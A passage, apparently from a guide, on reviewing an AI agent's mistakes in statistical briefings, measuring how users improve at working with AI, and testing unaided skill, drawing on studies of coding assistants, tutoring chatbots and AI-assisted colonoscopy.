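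The analyst can separate the three by giving the agent the same report five times with the old instruction and five times with a new one that adds "use revised values where the table has them". Each run starts in a new session, so that no earlier correction influences it, and uses the same model version as the original run.

| Old instruction | New instruction | Most likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
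| Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Instruction | Keep the new wording |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | Choice of task | Read such tables by hand |
| Mostly right | Mostly right | A slip by the AI | Rely on a better check |

Suppose the old instruction fails in four of five runs and the new one in none of five. If the wording made no difference, all four failures would occur under the old instruction only about 2% of the time, so the old instruction probably caused them. If it had failed only twice, that chance would be 22%, and the analyst would need more runs. A single rerun wouldn't be enough, because its result might be luck.

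The analyst may learn little by asking the agent why it chose 412, although asking would be quicker. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six leading models misjudged which text a teenager had written, learned that they were wrong, and explained the mistake. They blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model opened by thanking the user in 108 of its 114 explanations. The models had made real mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that they would accept blame for somebody else's. But if a model nearly always blames itself, the analyst can't tell from its apology whether the instruction was at fault.

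The analyst rewrites the instruction to request revised values, with the column heading beside each figure, and starts checking the heading as well as the number. This check would also catch a slip by the agent or a table it can't read. The division of work stays the same, because the agent read the table correctly once it knew what to look for. The analyst then tries the new wording on a different report with revised figures, since a rule that works on one table may not work on others.

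### Keeping the lesson in a standing instruction

A lesson in the analyst's notes doesn't reach the agent. Many systems let users save a standing instruction, a text that the system adds to every new session. The analyst could add this entry:

"Where a table gives both first estimates and revised values, use the revised value. Write the column heading beside every figure."

The second sentence makes the first one checkable, since the analyst or a script can easily see whether a heading is missing or reads "first estimate". An instruction like "Be careful with revisions" would give them nothing to check. Based on a trial of an AI that helped people reflect, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) similarly recommends writing rules so that transcripts show whether they were followed, and then checking the transcripts. Its rules governed conversations rather than tables, but the advice should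 apply to both.

The analyst keeps separate notes on the reason for each rule, the date, the model version and the test that supported it. Otherwise nobody will know in six months whether the rule is still needed. When the company replaces the model, the analyst can rerun the test without the rule and delete the rule if the new model gets the table right.

Adding a rule after every error may draw the agent's attention away from other problems. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI reviewers that had files of extra guidance with reviewers that did not, using student data analysis projects. The guidance led reviewers to look more at statistical methods, but those without it did best at finding errors in the code. Overall, the guided reviewers found no more of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified than the unguided ones did. An analyst who adds five rules about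 trade tables should therefore still check the energy figures.

### Reviewing a briefing that went well

The next briefing goes out on time, every figure passes its check, and no reader complains. But according to the log, none of that week's tables had a revised column, so the new rule was never used. The briefing's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the rule works.

The same four questions help here, and it also helps to ask which check would have caught an error if there had been one. Suppose the agent noted beside one figure that the table's heading didn't give the unit. The analyst had asked for headings to catch outdated estimates, but the request also exposed the missing unit, which is a good reason to keep asking for them.

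After a success, the analyst may also be tempted to drop a check. Suppose the analyst has traced the 30 figures outside the trade tables each week for four weeks and found no errors in the 120 figures. If 2.5% of the agent's figures were wrong, the analyst would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no errors. At that rate, the next 30 figures would more likely than not include at least one error. Four weeks without errors are a reason to check the trade figures first, but they don't justify sending the others untraced.

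### Letting an AI draft the review

An AI can read a long log in seconds, so it is a natural choice to write the review. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an unusually careful method. An AI judge reviewed agents' attempts at 100 research tasks. It first reported any defect it could support with evidence, without a list of what to look for, and later sorted the defects into categories. An automatic checker examined the structure and numbers of each review and sent back any that failed for another attempt. People also checked how well the judge's labels agreed with human judgement.

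An analyst can apply the same demand for evidence to a weekly briefing without building all of that. Every statement about what happened should point to a line in the log or a place in the source, so the analyst can look it up. The reviewer should also be a new session or a different model, so the agent doesn't review its own work.

A review that cites evidence can still reach an unsound conclusion. *AJ-Bench* (2026) sorts the mistakes of AI judges into four kinds: failing to use a needed tool, using the wrong one, misreading its output, and reasoning badly from accurate evidence. The last is the hardest for the analyst to notice, because every quotation in the review will be correct.

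AI reviewers also tend to raise too many points. In *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (2026), agents that assessed software designs found a broad range of risks but often put minor details ahead of structural problems. They also made generic points when they knew little about the project. A long list can still be useful. The AI reviewers in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* raised 12 or 13 points per project that human reviewers hadn't, including some apparent errors in the code. But the analyst has time to act on perhaps three points, and can ask for the three that would most affect the briefing's readers.

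The analyst should answer the question about causes before reading the AI's answer. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students practised therapy conversations and then reflected on either the whole session or a single remark of their own, with or without AI feedback. They rated reflecting on a single remark with feedback as the most useful. In 15 of 17 of these reflections, they revised the remark after seeing the feedback, and in ten of those they combined their own words with the AI's suggestion instead of copying it. The trial measured how useful students found the exercise and doesn't show that they became better therapists. Still, it suggests that the analyst could take one wrong figure, write down the likely cause, and then compare that explanation with the AI's draft.

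If the AI writes the whole review and the analyst only reads it, the analyst is like the soldiers who listened to an umpire's critique. It probably works better for the AI to fill in what happened and the analyst to answer the other three questions. The analyst knows what the briefing was for, can run the test that separates the causes, and will have to make any changes to the instruction or the checks.

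## Measuring improvement at working with AI

One review may improve an instruction or a check. To find out whether such changes make someone better at working with AI, the analyst has to compare many tasks over several months. The analyst can do this with a learning curve, which plots performance against practice.

### The power law of practice

On many repeated tasks, people cut their time by about the same percentage whenever the number of attempts doubles. The power law of practice expresses this as a formula:

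time on task n = time on task 1 × n^(−b)

Here n is the attempt number, and b sets how fast the person improves. Suppose the analyst starts using the agent for a new product, a country profile with 20 figures, and the first one takes 100 minutes. If b is 0.152, the time falls by 10% each time the number of attempts doubles.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 100 | 90 | 81 | 73 | 66 |

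The second profile takes ten minutes less than the first, but after the eighth, it takes another eight profiles to save seven more minutes. An analyst who seems to have stopped improving after two months may still be learning at the same rate, measured as the percentage of time saved with each doubling of completed profiles.

The law fits average times across many people better than individuals' times, which often follow other curves. It also leaves out any minimum time. Tracing 20 figures at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, so the analyst can't get below that without changing how they check.

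A single analyst's times are also noisy. If times typically vary by about ten minutes per profile for reasons unrelated to skill, the averages of two sets of four profiles will typically differ by about seven minutes by chance. That is as large as the expected gain between the eighth attempt and the sixteenth.

### When a new model arrives

Suppose the AI company releases a new model just before the eighth profile, which takes 55 minutes instead of 73. An analyst who attributes all the improvement since the first profile to practice will conclude that each doubling of the number of profiles completed cuts the time by 18%. At the original rate of 10%, reaching 55 minutes would have taken about 51 profiles, or a year of weekly work.

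The record can't show where the extra 18 minutes came from, because any of several causes could have produced the same 55 minutes. The new model may be faster or more accurate, the analyst may have found a better way to instruct it or checked less, or that week's country may have been easy.

Even with more than two years of records from hundreds of developers, He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of three major new models from that of growing experience, because everyone got access to each new model in the same month and developers were using AI more heavily at the same time.

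Rerunning saved instructions on a different model helps because the worker's contribution stays fixed. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, a study of 1,893 people who tried to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. They randomly assigned some people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others to the newer DALL-E 3. Everyone made at least ten attempts, and those using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches, by about 0.19 standard deviations.

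The researchers then ran the instructions written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. This produced 51% of the improvement, and they credited that share to the model. The rest came from the people using DALL-E 3, who had written longer and more detailed instructions.

However, those better instructions gave no reliable benefit on the old model. Someone who had tried them there first would have credited about 12% of the improvement to the instructions and 88% to the model. The shares depend on the order of the comparison because detailed instructions help more when the model can follow them.

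The analyst therefore can't use the 51% to estimate their own gains, and the figure comes from 2023 image generators. The study's method is more useful. Jahani and colleagues generated ten images from each instruction because a single result might be luck, and they reran both models at the same time in case OpenAI had changed them since the experiment.

The analyst can do something similar with a country report whose 20 correct figures are already known. It should be one that neither instruction was written for, because the newer instruction may contain fixes for errors in particular reports. After five runs of each combination, the average number of wrong figures might be:

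| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from the first profile | 6 | 3 |
| Instruction from the eighth profile | 5 | 1 |

Errors have fallen from six to one. The new model accounts for three or four of the five errors eliminated, and the better instruction for the rest, depending on which the analyst changes first.

This test covers only the instructions. It can't show whether the analyst has become better at choosing tasks or catching errors, which are also collaboration skills, and it doesn't measure the analyst's time. To measure time, the analyst could toss a coin before each of the next eight profiles to decide which model to use, then compare how long the profiles took with each model. Both tests need the old model, so it's best to run them before the company withdraws it.

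### What to write in the log

The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so the log needs measurements as well as impressions. It also needs enough detail about each task for the analyst to compare similar tasks.

| Entry | Example | How far it resists self-deception |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Country profile, 20 figures, familiar country | Well, if written before starting |
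| Model version | Name, version and settings | Well, if copied from the tool |
| Objective | Every figure traceable, under 75 minutes | Well, if written before starting |
| Predicted time | 70 minutes | Well, if written before starting |
| Actual time | 62 minutes of the analyst's own time | Well, if a clock supplies it |
| Confidence | 80% sure that no wrong figure remains | Well, if written before delivery |
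| Errors found before delivery | 2 among 20 figures traced | Partly, because it depends on how hard the analyst looks |
| Errors found after delivery | 1 within 30 days | Fairly well, because other people report them |
| Rework | 12 minutes correcting the draft | Partly, because it can pass for ordinary editing |
| Lesson | "Ask for the column heading beside each figure" | Poorly, until the analyst tests it |

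Most of these entries are more reliable because the analyst writes them before knowing the result. An analyst who has written "familiar country" can't decide afterwards that a slow profile was a difficult one. The analyst also needs a written record of a 70-minute prediction, because people tend to remember predictions as closer to the result than they were. The confidence entries become useful after about 20 profiles. If the analyst was 80% sure each time that the profile had no errors, about 16 of the 20 should have none. The analyst can also calculate a Brier score from these entries.

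The count of errors found before delivery is the easiest measure to misread. A fall from four to one may mean the draft was better or the analyst checked less carefully. Recording how many figures the analyst traced helps, but the analyst can trace all 20 carelessly. A colleague could test the checking by changing three figures in a copy of the draft and seeing how many the analyst finds.

Counting errors found after delivery has a different weakness. Readers may take weeks to notice an error, so last week's profile will nearly always look better than one from March. The analyst can correct for this by counting only errors reported within 30 days of delivery and leaving out profiles delivered less than 30 days ago. Some errors will never be noticed, so a count of zero means only that nobody reported one.

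Time and errors have to be read together. An analyst who stops tracing figures will produce a beautiful learning curve.

### When the mix of tasks changes

An average can improve while performance on every kind of task gets worse. Suppose the analyst writes ten profiles in January and ten in June:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar countries | 2 profiles, 50 minutes each | 8 profiles, 55 minutes each |
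| Unfamiliar countries | 8 profiles, 100 minutes each | 2 profiles, 110 minutes each |
| Average time | 90 minutes | 66 minutes |

The average time per profile fell by 27%, although both kinds of profile took 10% longer. With January's mix of countries, the June average would have been 99 minutes.

The opposite mistake is probably more common with AI, because people take on harder work as their tools improve. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated freelance price of the average session's work rose by 27%. A programmer whose work changed this way could become much more capable without finishing sessions any sooner.

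AI can help more with some tasks than with others, even when the tasks have the same name. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers who started using AI increased their output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. A developer who moved from old code to new would therefore seem to have become much better at working with AI, even if their skill hadn't changed.

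The analyst can handle this by comparing only tasks of the same type, using a few broad types so that each contains enough tasks. It also helps to repeat one standard task every few months, with fresh material of similar difficulty so that the results don't partly measure memory.

### Experienced users and those who quit

People who have used AI for longer seem to get better results. Anthropic (2026) examined a week of conversations from February for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The gap was about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrow kinds of task, and about 4 points when they also adjusted for the model, the country and the type of use.

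People who had used Claude longer also went back and forth with it more and were less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction. This fits the idea that people learn by using AI, but Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded. It could not see whether the results proved useful afterwards, so its ratings may partly reflect the style of the conversation.

A bigger difficulty is that the people who signed up early and stayed are an unusual group. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, so their average is 70%. If five of the more successful users and 30 of the less successful ones leave within six months, the remaining 65 will average 74% even if nobody has improved.

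Anthropic acknowledges this problem and notes that early users may also have been more technical from the start. Comparing people on the same task removes some of the difference, but the comparison still excludes users who left.

Early adopters can differ greatly from their colleagues. At the company that aimed to double output, developers who adopted AI early were producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than the others before they started using it. Comparing them with non-users would have greatly overstated AI's effect.

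Students' reports raise the same problem. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), students who had used generative AI for more than three years were much more likely to report gains in creativity and independent thinking than those who had used it for one to three years. The researchers caution that they compared different groups rather than following the same students over time. The students also judged their own gains.

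### Following the same workers over time

A better approach is to compare each person with their own earlier work. He and colleagues did this for developers who started using AI in different months, and used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. Developers' monthly pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and grew further as they accumulated AI-written code. The researchers' main estimate of the total gain by April 2026 was 46%.

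The evidence that this is a learning curve is mixed. Productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, so their high output may partly cause their greater experience rather than result from it. When the researchers measured experience in months since adoption instead, the average gain did not rise steadily. It was 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine.

How much people used AI mattered more than how long they had used it. The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as many pull requests as before, both in the first month and in the ninth, while light users produced no more than before. Gradual learning can't easily explain such a large increase in the first month. Heavy users may have had more suitable work, or a busy period may have increased both their AI use and their output.

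Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, tracked 16,223 engineers at Microsoft, which owns the Copilot coding assistant, week by week over 43 weeks of 2025. After adjusting for time spent coding and browsing, they found that engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot heavily than in weeks when they didn't use it.

The researchers tested several other explanations. An engineer's heavy use of Copilot hardly predicted how much teammates produced, so a team-wide deadline probably wasn't responsible. Using Copilot in Word or Outlook didn't predict more code either. Still, engineers may use Copilot more in weeks when their tasks suit it. Even if Copilot caused the whole difference, a more productive week with the tool doesn't show that anyone became better at using it.

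*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the same employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Comparing employees with themselves removes differences between people, but it doesn't separate the effect of better tools from the effect of using them better. Anthropic is also an unusual place to study because its employees build the models they use.

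None of these three studies kept the AI unchanged while measuring how workers' skill developed over months. The clearest evidence that users learn comes from the image experiment, in which people worked with one model for a single session of up to 25 minutes. Jahani and colleagues report that participants improved by trial and error. It is not yet known whether such learning continues for a year or carries over to the next model.

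Some of what looks like skill with AI may also be knowledge of the subject. In Anthropic's coding sessions, success differed most between people who knew almost nothing about the task and those with a working knowledge of it. The analyst may therefore improve more by learning to read trade statistics than by refining instructions to the AI, and could record any such study in the log's lesson column.

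### Does writing about the work speed learning?

The lesson column is based on the assumption that people learn faster if they write down what happened. The best-known support for this is *Learning by Thinking* (Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues, 2014), a working paper whose 2023 revision reports ten experiments with 4,340 people. Given the choice, most participants chose more practice over reflecting on what they had already done. *Learning by Thinking* argues that this is often a mistake, and that reflection helps most early in learning, once people have enough experience to reflect on.

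Its standing is uncertain because one of its authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fraud in other research. She denies the accusations. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research* describes a project that a group of her co-authors started to review the studies she had led. One of them, Juliana Schroeder, had worked with Gino on seven articles. According to Seadle, in *The Many Co-Authors Project*, Schroeder began looking for the raw data behind each experiment and trying to rerun the analyses.

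Accusations about other papers don't show that these ten experiments are wrong, and the paper has three other authors. But it would be unwise to rely on it until independent researchers have checked its data or repeated its experiments.

Without it, the case for written reflection is modest. After-action reviews have good support, but most of those studied were conversations. Programmes that had people record their progress toward a goal worked somewhat better on average than those that didn't, although the programmes also differed in other ways. The programming students who had to write a reflection when they asked an AI for a hint didn't solve problems better than the rest.

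A short note takes very little time to write. On the analyst's original learning curve, the ninth profile would take only about a minute less than the eighth. If a lesson takes three minutes to write and saves one minute per profile, it makes up for the writing time after three profiles. Pages of reflection every week would be much harder to justify.

The note is more useful if the next few profiles could show it to be wrong. For example, "Asking for column headings should bring rework below ten minutes on the next three profiles" can be tested with the figures already kept in the log, while "Be more careful with tables" is too vague to test.

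### When the log becomes an appraisal

A complete log also records someone's mistakes in detail, and an employer may want to use it to decide on pay, promotion or dismissal. This worry is realistic, since Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that He and colleagues cite, dismissed engineers who hadn't adopted AI tools.

Ranking analysts by how few errors they log can put a careless analyst ahead of a careful one, because the log includes only the errors they find. Suppose two analysts each receive a draft with four wrong figures out of 20. One traces all 20, then logs and corrects the four errors. The other traces five, logs one error and sends out the draft with the other three still in it.

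Both will soon learn to find fewer errors, or at least to record fewer. They can also predict 90 minutes for a 60-minute task, call a routine profile difficult, and leave out lessons that make them look incompetent. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The analyst also loses a way to notice their own overconfidence, because the entries that reveal it are the riskiest to write honestly.

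Targets don't always lead to cheating. He and colleagues found little sign that developers had gamed their company's target for pull requests, but software counted those. Only the analyst knows how confident they were or how carefully they checked, so entries about either are easy to falsify and hard for anyone else to verify.

Keeping the log entirely private also has a drawback. In the experiments on goal monitoring, people benefited more on average when they reported their progress to someone, though probably few of them were risking their jobs by doing so. The analyst might get the benefits of both privacy and reporting by sharing the log with a trusted colleague who has no say over their pay. Removing names before showing it to a manager offers little protection in a team of four.

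Employers have a legitimate interest in the quality of the work, and an error that has reached readers needs correcting whatever happens to the log. But a manager can measure quality by having someone else trace a random sample of figures from the delivered profiles. This takes more effort than ranking people by their logs, but it gives the analyst a reason to find errors before delivery rather than hide them.

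## Tracking what a worker can still do without AI

A manager who traces figures in delivered profiles learns how good the profiles are, but not what the analyst could do without the agent. The log doesn't show this either, because it covers only work done with the agent. Even if the agent is always available, the analyst needs unaided skill to notice wrong figures.

Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, can free people's attention and even help them remember new material, according to *Designing Against Deskilling*, which reports an experiment at LMU Munich. The risk of harm depends on what they hand over. A student who asks how to start a fraction problem still has to solve it, but one who asks for the answer loses the practice. Asking for the finished product makes sense for someone who has to file a tax return and doesn't want to learn how.

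### Why the log misses a loss of skill

Assisted performance can rise while unaided skill falls, because the AI may improve by more than the worker declines. Suppose that over ten briefings in spring, the agent gets 40 figures wrong and the analyst catches 36, so four reach readers. By autumn, a better agent gets ten wrong over ten briefings, and the analyst, now out of practice, catches seven. Three wrong figures reach readers instead of four, but the analyst's catch rate has fallen from 90% to 70%.

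A complete list of errors would show this, but the log contains only those that somebody noticed. If readers report one error in each period, the analyst seems to have caught 36 of 37 in spring and 7 of 8 in autumn, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Larger records have the same weakness. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but differ in skill, because one uses AI to replace practice and the other to add to it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues more generally that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and give little evidence of whether they are forming new ones.

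### Students and programmers learning something new

Researchers have to take the AI away to measure unaided skill, and few have done so. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) found 584 empirical papers for *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*. Only 21 of them concerned AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports.

The best-known exception is a mathematics trial at a high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with only their notes and textbook, some also had an ordinary GPT-4 chat, and some had a GPT-4 tutor with safeguards that steered it towards hints instead of full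 answers. Afterwards, everyone took an exam without AI.

The ordinary chat produced the 48% gain in practice and the 17% loss in the exam mentioned earlier. Students with the tutor did 127% better than the control group in practice, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented the loss in the exam, but its users still did no better in the exam than students who studied without AI.

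Adults learning a skill for work showed a similar loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. At that effect size (*d* = 0.74), a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group wasn't reliably faster, though all 26 of its members finished both tasks and only 22 of the 26 others did. The largest gap was in finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks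 and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them this skill.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
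| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People chose these approaches themselves and only two used the last one, so the table can't establish that it works best. Those two may simply have been strong programmers. The table still gives a reason to be careful with logs, which might not distinguish the first group from the last because both submitted AI-written code.

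AI help may also make people give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 fraction problems with AI and then worked without it. They then solved fewer problems and skipped more than a control group did. However, more people seem to have dropped out of the control group, which could have exaggerated the gap if the weaker participants were the ones who left.

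### When confidence rises faster than learning

People may not notice that they have learned less. In *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support*, Yong, Estey and Nacenta (2026) followed 12 second-year computing students through three 90-minute sessions, each on a new topic. The students had one session with a human tutor, one with a tool that animates algorithms, and one with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They rated their confidence in their own abilities before and after, and took a quiz without help.

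| Help | Rise in confidence (133-point scale) | Quiz score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Animation tool | 10.5 | 5.4 |
| Copilot | 8.8 | 4.4 |

Yong and colleagues estimated a 97% probability that the tutor led to higher quiz scores than Copilot, but only an 82% probability that Copilot raised confidence more than the tutor did. One of the researchers was the tutor. Also, no students worked without help, so the study can't show that Copilot was worse than no help.

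The conversations suggest a reason for the lower scores. Students asked the tutor 12 times whether something they had understood or written was correct, but never asked Copilot this. One student did realise what was happening, and apologised to the researcher, saying "I'm doing no learning", after having Copilot write a whole function.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* found that people who had played a board game with an AI's help rated their success in a later unassisted round higher than people who had never had help did, but they did not reliably perform better. An analyst who feels as capable as last year should therefore still take a test without AI.

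### Experienced doctors and AI

Unlike the students and programmers, who were learning something new, an analyst who has followed energy statistics for years risks losing a skill they already have. The main evidence on this kind of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

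In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

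The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so another change that winter may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further published objections, including that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking.

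The number of adenomas found per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43. Critics point out that this drop wasn't statistically significant, but that objection is weaker than it sounds, because the drop was about 20%, close to the 21% fall in the detection rate. The count varied too much between patients for the study to rule out chance. It is more reassuring that doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

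A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before the AI was introduced and 30.0% after it was removed. Among experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

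Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. An analyst who uses an agent every week is more like the Polish doctors. Trainees may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better without it than doctors who hadn't, but the study covered only six doctors and used existing records.

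### Using AI without learning less

Other studies have found no harm to learning, and some have found a benefit. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, and its gains didn't differ reliably from those of the human-tutor group.

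*Designing Against Deskilling* cites a study by Lehmann and colleagues in which access to a language model had no average effect on learning. People who used the model to generate solutions understood less, while people who asked it for explanations understood more, so an average of zero can hide both effects. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of programming studies in which AI raised productivity while people used it but had no significant effect on what they learned.

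Left to themselves, people often choose the less useful kind of help. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI tools and found that students mainly wanted answers. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, people asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once help was removed, though they may have been weaker solvers to begin with.

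### Showing learners what they hand over

In a preregistered study in August 2026, the LMU Munich team tested whether learners would ask for fewer complete answers if they could see how they had been using the AI. The 704 participants, UK adults aged 18 to 80, practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, the assistant explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only if asked. Everyone saw the correct solution after each problem.

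The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One practised without AI, another had only the assistant, and a third had the assistant and received feedback after each problem. An AI wrote this feedback from the learner's conversation, in three short parts: how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about their understanding next time. The AI didn't tell learners how much help to request.

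A fourth group earned points instead. A correct answer was worth ten points if the learner had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no monetary value. The fifth group had both feedback and points.

| Group | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Score on the test without AI |
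|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The main analysis compared the two groups that received feedback with the two that had AI but no feedback. Feedback lowered the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test question right (odds ratio 1.51). People who received feedback asked for the complete answer on about one problem in nine, compared with one in six for those who didn't, and their average score was about a third of a question higher out of six.

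These results are borderline. The team had announced that it would test only for effects in the direction it expected, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and 0.98 to 2.33 for test scores, both include 1, the value for no effect.

Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. Just under 40% of people asked for at least one complete answer, whether or not they received feedback. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it.

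The points had no significant effect on requests for complete answers (odds ratio 0.66, interval 0.31 to 1.40) or on test scores (0.76, interval 0.50 to 1.18). The points did reduce overall use of the assistant. The researchers suggest that the points discouraged people from asking for help but did not help them decide when they needed it.

Feedback improved neither calibration nor discrimination. People practised more of the work themselves but did not become better judges of what they knew, so this kind of feedback can't replace a test.

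AI access alone did not significantly lower scores. People with only the assistant scored 62%, against 65% for people without AI. The odds ratio was 0.80, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.51, so the true effect could be a considerable loss or gain. The assistant's design may have limited any harm, since people had to ask for a complete answer and most never did. In the experiment on persistence, which also used fractions, 61% of people said they had used the AI mainly to get answers.

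The feedback group scored about the same as people who had practised without AI. The feedback may have prevented a small loss, but there is no sign that it made practising with AI better than practising without it.

### From fractions to professional skill

The LMU experiment took one short session, and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted a week. Most adults learned fractions at school, so the participants were partly refreshing an old skill. Every problem also had one right answer, whereas the analyst has to decide which of 40 correct figures matters most. That skill takes years to develop and is harder to mark.

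Professionals probably also learn little from work they hand over, and the results from programmers learning Trio support this. But we can infer almost nothing from the size of the effect on fractions about how quickly an experienced analyst would get worse at reading energy statistics. The colonoscopy studies are more relevant, but their results conflict, so an analyst who wants to know how quickly their own skill declines has to measure it.

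### Scheduling unaided tests

The analyst should test the skills needed to check the agent, the skills they are still learning, and any they would need urgently if the agent failed. A schedule might look like this:

| Skill | Test without the agent | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Catching wrong figures | Find errors that a colleague has planted in an old draft | Monthly |
| Reading trade tables, which the analyst is still learning | Extract 20 figures from tables with known answers | Monthly |
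| Finding the main change in energy statistics | Write an opening paragraph from the sources, for a colleague to judge | Every three months |
| Formatting charts by hand | None | Never |

No study has established how often to test. If the Polish result reflects a loss of skill, the loss appeared within about three months, so a yearly test could come far too late. At two minutes per figure, the trade test takes a manageable 40 minutes a month, but testing all of these skills weekly would take too much time.

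The date should be fixed in advance, as it was for the Polish doctors, because an analyst who chooses the day will tend to choose one with good results. The agent also has to be switched off. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though those in the second pilot had been explicitly warned not to.

A drop in one worker's results may be due to chance. One experienced doctor in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 36.1% of patients in one period and 28.5% in the next, a larger drop than the Polish average. Even with more than 200 patients in each period, a drop that large would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so one such result among 13 doctors is not surprising.

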